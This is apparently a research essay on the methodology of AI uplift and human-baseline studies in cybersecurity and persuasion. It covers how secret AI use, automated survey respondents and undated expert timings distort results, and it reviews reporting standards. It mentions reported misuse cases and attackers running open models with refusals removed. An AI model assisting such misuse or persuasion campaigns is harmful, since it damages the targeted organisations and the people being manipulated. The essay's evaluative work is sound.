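Suppose a security task took professionals 8 hours in 2023 and takes them 2 hours now with their ordinary tools, which include AI. A new model completes half of such tasks. Its time horizon is 8 hours by the 2023 timings and 2 hours by the current ones. This fourfold difference is two doublings, which take 11.4 months at Lyptus's rate. Readers who don't know when the professionals were timed could misjudge the state of the technology by that much.

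The error is even larger for first-solve times. At picoCTF, the median for hard challenges fell from about 40 minutes in 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026. Building a test set from the 2026 times instead of the 2025 times would make the same model's time horizon about an eighth as long, a difference equivalent to 17 months of progress.

Updating human completion times every year can completely hide AI progress. Suppose last year's model could complete tasks that took people 4 hours in 2023 and 2 hours with last year's tools. This year's model can complete tasks that took people 8 hours in 2023 and take them 2 hours with current tools. The model's time horizon, meaning how long people need for the tasks it can complete, has doubled by the 2023 timings but stayed at 2 hours by each year's own timings.

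Keeping the 2023 times is better for tracking what models can do, while current times are more useful to an employer who wants to know how much of a professional's present work a model could take over. Mixing the two is worse than using either alone. If researchers time new, long tasks with people who use AI but keep the old times for short tasks, a task that would once have taken 8 hours is recorded as a 2-hour task. When the model fails at it, the result counts as a failure on a short task, which makes the estimated horizon too low.

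### Which attacker to compare with

Real attackers already use AI. Peters summarises two cases Anthropic disclosed in 2025. In one, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, and Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. In the other, a low-skilled criminal used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations. Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It selected accounts it had enough detail on, so the analysis can't show what share of attackers use AI.

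Without a new model, people like these would use an older agent or a free one, so a release decision should rest on a comparison with those. Lyptus found that open-source models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, which is also its estimate of how long time horizons take to double. At that rate, the best open model would have about half the time horizon of the best closed model.

For novices who have never attacked anything, AI may affect whether they start at all. Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, and suggest that it gave them basic skills or the motivation to continue. But the trial recruited all its participants to attempt an attack, so it could not measure how many people would try only because an agent made attacking look easy. It may therefore have missed part of AI's effect on the number of attackers.

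Half of the RAND participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. That is realistic for someone using an unmodified public chatbot, but an attacker using an open model with its refusals removed would lose less time.

Most of these studies also have no one actively defending the targets. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders, who may have AI of their own. Researchers would then need to choose the defenders' tools as carefully as the control group's. A trial that pits attackers with the latest agents against defenders with 2023 tools would probably exaggerate the danger to any organisation that has updated its defences.

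## Human comparisons in persuasion studies

A persuasion study needs two groups of people, persuaders and recipients. The persuaders write messages or argue in a chat, and their results are the human baseline for AI persuaders. The recipients report their opinions, usually before and after reading a message or having a conversation. AI use distorts the result differently in each group. A persuader who secretly copies from a chatbot makes people look more persuasive than they are, and a program posing as a recipient has no opinion to change.

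In most of these studies, the AI does the persuading itself. The gap between AI and human persuaders therefore measures the gain from replacing a person with AI, which may differ from the uplift a person would get from using it.

### Human writing from 2024

Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024) compared arguments written by its models with arguments of about 250 words written by online participants. The most persuasive human writers could earn a bonus. Other participants rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument for it. Claude 3 Opus's arguments changed these ratings about as much as the human-written arguments did.

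OpenAI took its human baseline from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Raters scored replies by people and by models, and OpenAI calculated how often a random model reply would outscore a random human one. In December 2024 it placed its o1 model between the 80th and 90th percentiles of human replies.

If researchers collected either sample again now, they could not assume that people had written it. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, used an LLM when asked to summarise medical abstracts. They studied only 44 workers. But a chatbot can write a short argument just as easily, and a bonus for the best one gives workers a reason to use it. In a later experiment with colleagues, they found that asking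 workers not to use LLMs and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half.

Reddit comments can also contain AI-written text. In April 2025, the moderators of r/ChangeMyView disclosed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments there. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI now writes a growing share of social media posts, including in political forums.

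Suppose a model's replies win 85% of comparisons with replies that people wrote themselves. If 20% of the "human" replies come from an equally good model, the win rate falls to 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 50% = 78%, although the model is as persuasive as before. Using only replies from before ChatGPT's release would ensure that people wrote them. But those replies are about the disputes of their time, and newer models may have seen them in training.

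### Live debates with AI banned

Researchers can collect a new human baseline by having people debate in real time. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) recruited 900 Americans for short online debates between December 2023 and April 2024. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4 on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, politics and other personal details.

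With those details, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the cases where the two weren't equally persuasive. Without them, it was not significantly more or less persuasive than a person. The paper originally reported that personalised GPT-4 also significantly outperformed the non-personalised version. In their *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues explain that this comparison had used the wrong reference category. Correcting this raised the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07.

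When two people debated each other, each was both a persuader and a recipient, so if one used a chatbot, the other's change of opinion would wrongly count as the work of a human persuader. Salvi and colleagues banned generative AI and checked every debate by hand. They replaced 20 debates, about 3% of the total, that showed plagiarism or clear signs of AI use, such as implausibly fast writing. More debates could have involved AI, because someone who reworded a chatbot's argument and typed it slowly would probably have passed the check.

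*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi et al., 2025) gave human persuaders more reason to try hard. Of its 1,242 participants, 354 earned bonuses for steering someone towards a right or wrong answer in a ten-question quiz. The quiz takers, who earned money for correct answers, followed the persuader's advice 67.5% of the time when it came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% when it came from a person. Claude's lead was 10.3 percentage points for wrong answers and 3.5 for right ones.

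The researchers threatened to exclude anyone who used AI or searched the web. Few persuaders probably pasted in long AI-written messages. Human persuaders wrote 14 words per chat on average, against Claude's 70, so at most a fifth of their chats could have been as long as Claude's average. They could still have asked a chatbot for an idea and typed it in a few words.

In a follow-up study, Liu, Salvi and colleagues compared the model DeepSeek v3 with the human persuaders from their first study, as a historical control, and included no new ones. On the question types used in both studies, quiz takers followed DeepSeek's advice 62.6% of the time and human advice 59.3% of the time, a difference that was not significant.

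### Ordinary people and experts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison so far, with four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 and 6,923 recipients. They disabled copying and pasting for everyone and prevented human persuaders from typing while waiting for a reply. In the first three experiments, recipients discussed British policy questions with either a person or one of several leading models. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat.

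| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
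| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with an AI coaching tool | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

AI beat every group, but its lead over ordinary workers was twice its lead over coached debaters. Readers can therefore learn little about the size of the gap from a claim that AI is "more persuasive than humans" unless it identifies the humans. Earlier studies also found different answers to whether AI matches people, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation in their results to context.

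The ban on pasting kept AI-written text out of the human messages, but it may have handicapped the persuaders. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A real campaigner can paste in prepared answers, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge, and might come closer to the unrestricted AI than the debaters did.

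The coached debaters also make it harder to define "unaided". Their tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still typed every message themselves. After coaching, they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5. Someone who has argued with chatbots for years has had a less organised version of the same training, and banning AI use during a study cannot undo it.

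In the fourth experiment, recipients could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers by 6.6 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, but they had to make their case in writing. Canvassing is mostly done by speaking, so the result may understate how persuasive they are in person.

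### What the control group does

To measure how persuasive someone is, researchers also need a control group that nobody tries to persuade. People often give a slightly different answer when asked the same question twice, so some of the change after a persuasive conversation might have happened anyway.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In the 2026 experiments, the control group chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o about a non-political topic, which also accounts for any effect of spending time talking to an AI. These controls used AI but weren't contaminated, because the AI didn't discuss the issue being measured.

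The choice of control matters less for comparisons between AI and human persuaders. If the control group's opinions rise by an extra point for some unrelated reason, the measured effects of AI and human persuaders both fall by a point, so the difference between them stays the same.

Comparison with a neutral chat can't show whether recipients changed their minds or just gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted, but a later survey gives some evidence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues questioned 2,782 recipients again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 but was still statistically significant, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. Politeness towards the researchers is unlikely to last that long, so at least some of the change was probably real.

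Recipients' reactions to AI can also change. In the study by Liu, Salvi and colleagues, Claude's lead over people was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each later question. The decline came mainly when Claude argued for wrong answers, and quiz takers became less compliant after they confidently rejected one. If the public learns the same caution from everyday use, an AI persuader tested in 2024 might do worse today with the same messages. A study that reuses scores from earlier recipients would not detect this change.

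### AI among the recipients

Most of these studies recruit recipients from online platforms, where some participants let AI write their answers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes an experiment that ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms. Its detection method flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific, which the persuasion studies above used, and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some were working together or one person controlled several accounts.

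The gap between the platforms is too large to be chance, but the Prolific figure comes from only four people, and its 95% interval runs from about 3% to 19%. Contamination may also be worse for some tasks. In a Prolific pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons, such as moving their own text, so 45% is not an estimate of AI use.

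Using a chatbot to write an answer is different from letting a program take the whole survey, because a person who gets help with wording may still read the persuasive message and change their mind. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that full automation was practical. According to *Public opinion trends in American society*, a fairly basic AI program passed nearly all the filters that online surveys commonly use. Westwood's experiment did not measure how many people run such programs.

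Older filters mostly catch people who aren't paying attention, and *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that LLMs can reliably follow complicated instructions. The 2025 persuasion study screened participants with a short writing task, and the 2026 experiments used GPT-4 to judge whether recipients were engaged. Both checks can remove careless people, but a program that writes fluent, relevant answers would probably pass. The live chat and the ban on pasting make it harder for someone to copy text between windows, but an agent that controls the browser can type its own replies.

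### How automated answers change the result

Suppose that people's average agreement with a policy is 50 out of 100 without persuasion and 60 with it, so the true effect is 10 points. Now suppose that programs give 20% of the answers in both groups, and that they always answer 70. The averages become:

- control group: 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 70 = 54
- treatment group: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 70 = 62

The measured effect is 8 points. The programs' own answer doesn't change this effect, because it adds the same amount to both averages. The effect shrinks by the share of answers that come from programs the message doesn't influence, just as contamination in a control group shrinks an effect by the share of the group affected.

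If all the participants flagged on Prolific had been such programs, a 10-point effect would appear as 9.2 points, or as 1.6 points at the Mechanical Turk rate.

In a study that compares AI with human persuaders, automated recipients shrink both measured effects by the same proportion. When human persuaders use AI, the measured human effect rises and the AI effect doesn't change. The table uses invented true effects of 13 points for AI and 8 for people, and assumes that a human persuader who uses AI becomes as effective as the AI.

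| Situation | AI's effect | Human effect | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden AI use | 13.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 20% of recipients are programs | 10.4 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 20% of human persuaders use AI | 13.0 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Both | 10.4 | 7.2 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

The second and third rows both have a gap of 4 points, but for different reasons, so a reader who saw only the gap couldn't tell which correction to make. Dividing by 0.8 gives the right gap in both cases, but in the third row it would also wrongly raise the AI's effect from 13 points to more than 16.

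An LLM that answers a survey also receives the persuasive message, and may report a change of mind because that is a plausible response. If 20% of respondents are LLMs, and their answers shift by 20 points while people's shift by 10, the measured effect is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 points, which overstates the AI's effect on people. Researchers could test for this by running several LLMs that respondents are likely to use through their own study and recording how far the answers move.

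The share of programs can also differ between groups, because people may give up on a long conversation that a program would finish. If programs that always answer 70 make up 10% of the control group and 20% of the treatment group, the averages are 52 and 62, and the measured effect of 10 happens to be correct. If the programs always answer 30, the averages are 48 and 54, and the measured effect is 6. Comparing each recipient's answers before and after the conversation largely solves this problem, because a program that always gives the same answer shows no change in either group, but the programs still dilute the measured effect.

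Westwood suggests relying more on sources such as face-to-face interviews and student samples. That would be expensive for a study with tens of thousands of recipients, but researchers could supervise a random subset, as they can with a control group. If opinions moved by 10 points under supervision and by 8 online, the difference would be consistent with 20% of the online answers being automated, although people may also concentrate better when watched.

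### An unaided writer or a campaign with AI

Comparing AI with unaided people shows whether AI has overtaken human ability. But the comparison can overstate what a new model adds to an influence campaign because, as in cybersecurity, some likely users already have an older model. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI for two-way text conversations.

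In the 2025 study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, the most persuasive standard model, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 points compared with no persuasive conversation. The August 2024 version moved them by 8.6. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a good laptop. Adding a system that picked the reply most likely to persuade raised its effect from about 6 points to about 9. A campaign that had been doing nothing would therefore gain nearly 12 points per conversation from the newer GPT-4o, but one already using the improved Llama would gain only about 3.

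The appropriate baseline also depends on what the campaign sends now. In the same study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive than a 200-word message that GPT-4o had written. A campaign that already sends AI-written messages could gain from switching to conversations even without a better model.

Cost may matter more than any of these differences. At the £140 an hour the canvassers earned, a typical 14-minute conversation costs about £33, before counting time spent waiting for a partner. An AI can hold thousands of conversations at once for far less. A campaign could therefore reach many more people with an AI, even if it were no more persuasive than a canvasser, and studies that report only the effect per conversation omit this advantage. However, the recipients were paid to take part, and few voters will spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger.

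Here too, a three-group trial could measure total and marginal uplift by having people try to persuade others unaided, with an existing chatbot or with the new model. Researchers should add a fourth group, in which recipients talk to the new model directly. If experienced campaigners using AI were less persuasive than AI alone, a study of only AI-assisted humans would understate what a fully automated campaign could achieve.

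### Persuasion outside the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, set persuasion thresholds by comparison with people. A model reached the Medium level if its content was about as effective as typical human writing of the day, and High if it was comparable to someone like a political campaign manager. The Medium comparison had no fixed date, so it would now include writing by people who use AI.

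OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion out of the framework. OpenAI said it would instead handle the risk through measures including its Model Spec (rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI now tracks a risk under the framework only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable".

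The last condition is debatable for persuasion. Most of the effect in the 2026 experiments had faded within ten months, which suggests that a single conversation does little permanent harm. But if an election is held a week after the conversation, even a temporary change in opinion could affect the result, which would stand after the effect fades.

The change also removed the persuasion threshold from OpenAI's framework. A result such as AI's 4.1-point lead over coached debaters may still influence the company's decisions, but it doesn't trigger any of the framework's safeguards. OpenAI's usage limits apply only to its own products, so they can't stop a campaign from running a model like the improved Llama on its own computers.

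## Judging a published uplift figure

Readers usually see an uplift figure as one number in a system card, an abstract or a news story. To judge it, they need to know what the comparison was, when the human data were collected, who the participants were, what tools they had, how researchers checked that they followed the rules, and which population the conclusion is about. Checking in that order saves time, because a figure with no stated comparison can't be judged even if the later questions have good answers.

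### What to look for, in order

An uplift figure may be a comparison with a control group in the same study, an earlier model, or a human score from somewhere else. Only a randomised control group isolates the effect of giving people AI. If the source reports a multiple, such as "three times as good", the reader should also find the two scores behind it.

The publication date is a poor guide to when people took the test. *CogArena* (2026), which tests AI agents on behavioural experiments, sets a good example by documenting the source of every human score it reuses, so a reader can trace the original study and its date. Of its 31 human baselines at one level of the test, 24 come from participant data that the original researchers released. According to the documentation, the images in one visual task are also probably easier than the photographs in the original study. People would therefore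 probably beat the old human score on the new images, so the comparison favours the agents.

A report should give the number of participants and describe what they knew, but many do not. *Think Fast* reports 733 attempts at problems by people recruited through professional networks, but it does not give the number of participants because its two sets of records shared no identifier. Its human times come only from the 495 correct attempts. If the people who failed would have needed longer, those times are too short for a typical participant.

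Studies differ in which tools they let people use when setting a "human baseline", so matching that baseline means different things in different studies. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, two people attempted each task as a human baseline, and both could use the coding assistant Claude Code. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a human baseline from 424 online workers, who could consult AI tools but not rely on them exclusively. *AwarenessBench* (2026) banned chatbots and search engines but allowed translation software, much of which now runs on AI.

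Telling a control group not to use AI doesn't show that participants complied. A reader can check whether the study used logs, supervision or an exit survey to detect AI use, and how many violations it found. A report of no violations means little if the study didn't look for any.

Finally, the conclusion may cover more people or tasks than the study did. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that misuse studies have to pick a particular route to the harm, and that finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others.

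### Which way each error pushes

| Problem | Usual effect on measured uplift | When the effect differs |
|---|---|---|
| Controls use AI | Lowers it | If AI makes people worse, the measured harm shrinks instead |
| Keen AI users refuse to take part | Lowers it | Raises it if they would have gained less than other people |
| Controls have lost unaided skill | Raises it, compared with people who never had AI | Lowers it if using AI has taught them the subject |
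| Controls are discouraged and try less | Raises it | Lowers it if they try harder to prove themselves |
| The weakest controls drop out | Lowers it if researchers count only finishers | Can raise it if researchers count dropouts as failures |
| The model starts refusing more requests mid-study | Lowers it | An update that improves the model raises it |
| Experts set an old score without AI | Makes a model look further ahead of today's working experts, who use AI | Understates its lead over today's unaided experts if their skill has fallen |
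| The model takes an easier version of the test than people did | Exaggerates its lead | A harder version hides part of its lead |

When AI advice is harmful, contaminated controls can make the measured uplift too high. In METR's early-2025 trial, where AI slowed developers down, secret AI use on the no-AI tasks would have hidden part of the slowdown. A worse tool than the one under test can also harm the controls. Suppose 10% of people succeed unaided and 40% succeed with a new model, but 30% of the controls follow a poor free chatbot's advice and only 5% of those succeed. The control group's success rate falls to 8.5%, and the measured uplift rises from 30 percentage points to 31.5.

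A loss of skill among novices makes an uplift figure wrong only for some questions. If today's novices are worse at working alone than novices were in 2021, a trial still correctly measures what AI adds for today's novices, but it doesn't measure uplift over the novices of 2021.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a long catalogue of such errors but gets the direction of one wrong. In its example, the controls who find the tasks hardest drop out, which leaves a more skilled control group. This would make the effect of AI look smaller, not larger as the paper claims. If 10 of 100 controls would succeed and 20 of those who would fail drop out, the control group's success rate rises from 10% to 12.5%.

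Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out by luck. Suppose 40% of people succeed with AI, 10% of today's novices succeed without it, and 14% of novices with the skills of 2021 would have. If a tenth of the controls secretly get the full benefit of AI, the control rate is 13% and the measured uplift is 27 points. That is close to the 26 points over the novices of 2021, but only because using today's novices adds 4 points and the contamination removes 3. The reader therefore needs at least a rough size for each error to work out the direction of the total error, because counting the rows of the table that apply to a study doesn't give it.

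### What the reporting standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for how developers report chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed tests that a model takes by itself. To get full marks for a human baseline, a developer must report the participant details mentioned earlier, the participants' scores and the uncertainty in them, the time allowed, how participants were motivated, and how long they spent on a typical question. The developer's own document must include all of this, even if someone else collected the data.

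None of these criteria requires developers to report when the people took the test. STREAM recommends human scores partly because they are "a more static comparison point" than the latest models' scores. That is true, since models change within months, but a developer could get full marks with an undated expert score from 2021. The criteria also require developers to mention any compliance problems they observed, but a developer that never checked for cheating would have none to report.

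An appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. It recommends reporting participants' experience with AI, any training they received, whether the model's safeguards were on, and what the researchers did to prevent contamination. It also warns about convenient samples, because an AI company's own employees may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, and people with security clearances may know far more about the subject. These recommendations are not among the 28 scored criteria.

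STREAM refers developers to a 2025 checklist by Kevin Wei and colleagues for fuller guidance on human baselines. It draws on their work in advising developers to calculate the necessary sample size in advance, report human and AI scores with comparable statistics, and disclose whether they shortened the test for people. Wei and colleagues also criticise claims that a model is "above human average" in reports that don't define who the humans are.

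The 2026 principles for randomised trials cover what STREAM leaves out. Under their 33 guidelines, researchers should define the population by both expertise and AI literacy, and measure both before assigning anyone to a group. They should also decide in advance what counts as compliance (for example, using the assigned AI tool for more than 80% of tasks) and track it with logs or screen recordings.

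The same document suggests replacing the label "uplift study" with a description: a trial of the effect of a named AI system on a named outcome, for a named population, compared with a named alternative. Paskov and colleagues keep "human uplift study" because the term is established, but call it a misnomer. Romero-Severson and colleagues consider the concept itself poorly defined and would prefer several well-defined measurements at key points in a laboratory procedure. Naming the population and the comparison seems the most useful of these changes, because it takes only one sentence and anyone who can't write that sentence has found a problem with the study.

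The principles are less convincing on statistical thresholds. They recommend p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, instead of the usual 0.05. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual threshold has only about a 50% chance at the stricter one. That may be acceptable when a company is advertising a productivity gain, but in a misuse trial it means missing more real dangers. The principles soften this by telling researchers to treat p-values as a continuous scale of evidence and always report the effect size. The document acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following its 33 guidelines makes studies better.

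Other guidance stops short of human studies altogether. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, covers only automated evaluations.

### How well companies comply

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti graded three system cards from spring 2025 against STREAM. For its best-documented test, OpenAI's card for o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. In the overall comparison, 16 of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one card, so companies could fill many of the gaps by copying each other. No card included an example question or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion.

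Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. This showed progress, but not whether the model had reached expert level. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the rest. This comparison is still flawed, as Reed and colleagues disclose, because on the virology test the experts had to find every correct statement, while the model only had to pick one answer.

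The format of the virology test makes a large difference to the scores. In OpenAI's card, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the single-answer version. When SecureBio ran the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Experts scored 22% on the harder version, so o3's lead over them is 22 points. Comparing the experts' score with o3's 59% on the single-answer version would overstate that lead as 37 points.

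Reed and colleagues all helped write STREAM, and they graded only three cards, chosen from companies that already disclosed more than most. The cards predate the standard, so the grades show what companies reported unprompted, not whether they have complied since. OpenAI has since improved some of its reporting, such as the virology scoring rule, but it still gives no dates for its human scores. Reed and colleagues excluded uplift trials, and no comparable audit of them seems to exist.

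Poor reporting of human data extends beyond AI companies. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined research papers from 2023 to 2025 in which people judged long computer-written texts. The papers often omitted basic details such as recruitment, even though the study gave credit for any information, however inadequate.

### Three results, six questions

The table applies the procedure to a laboratory trial, a hacking contest and a persuasion experiment. The last row lists what a reader still can't tell from the published account.

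| | Biology: Hong and colleagues | Cyber: Hack The Box | Persuasion: Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | 5.2% of novices with LLMs finished the core tasks, 6.6% without | AI teams' solve rate "3.2 times" that of human teams | AI moved opinions 4.1 points more than coached debaters did |
| Comparison | Randomised control group | Teams that chose to enter without AI agents | Debaters who had practised with an AI coach |
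| Date | Summer 2025 | November 2025 | Between October 2025 and May 2026 |
| People | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | 120 AI teams and 958 others, minus those that solved nothing | 43 elite debaters and paid online recipients |
| Tools | Internet with AI blocked | No AI agents | Typed replies, no pasting |
| Compliance | Blocking, monitoring and an exit survey | The company's classification of teams | Software that disabled pasting |
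| Population | Novices working alone in a laboratory | Teams that enter such contests | People paid to discuss British policy by text |
| Left open | How much controls used AI at home | Whether "human-only" teams asked chatbots for help | Whether debaters used a second device, and how many recipients were programs |

The biology trial has the best answers, while the contest has the most striking figure and the weakest comparison.

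### Wording a doubtful conclusion

A result can serve as a lower bound if every plausible error pushes it down. Suppose a trial measures an uplift of 21 points, with a confidence interval from 9 to 33, and the only serious problem is that some controls used a helpful chatbot. A fair summary is "probably more than 21 points, and very likely more than 9", because "at least 21 points" would ignore sampling error. If the controls may also have lost unaided skill, and the question is about uplift over people who never had AI, the figure is no longer a lower bound.

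When a study was sound but is now out of date, its estimate can be reported with a date. For the biology trial, a careful summary would be "In summer 2025, access to LLMs changed novices' completion rate by −1.4 percentage points compared with an internet connection without AI, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +7." This is more informative than "LLMs don't help novices", because the interval includes a 7-point gain, which would have doubled the control group's success rate. The persuasion result also needs a date, and a note that both sides were typing, because much of the AI's lead came from writing faster and at greater length.

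The 2026 principles suggest ending such a sentence with the limits of the claim. They also report that when researchers repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences, the new effects are typically less than half the size of the originals. An impressive figure from one small trial will therefore probably shrink if the trial is repeated.

Sometimes a study doesn't support any conclusion about uplift. The contest can't show how much a team would gain from being given AI, and no correction will fix that, because nobody knows how the AI teams would have done without it. The same is true when a study has no comparison, or has large errors of unknown size in opposite directions. Later documents that cite such a study should not report that it found no uplift. A developer still has to decide what to do about the model, and it should say that it is deciding without this evidence.

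Paskov and colleagues recommend basing policy on several studies with different designs. The variety of designs matters more than the number of studies. If the control participants in five online trials all use chatbots in another window, the five uplift estimates will be similar, and all of them will probably be too low.
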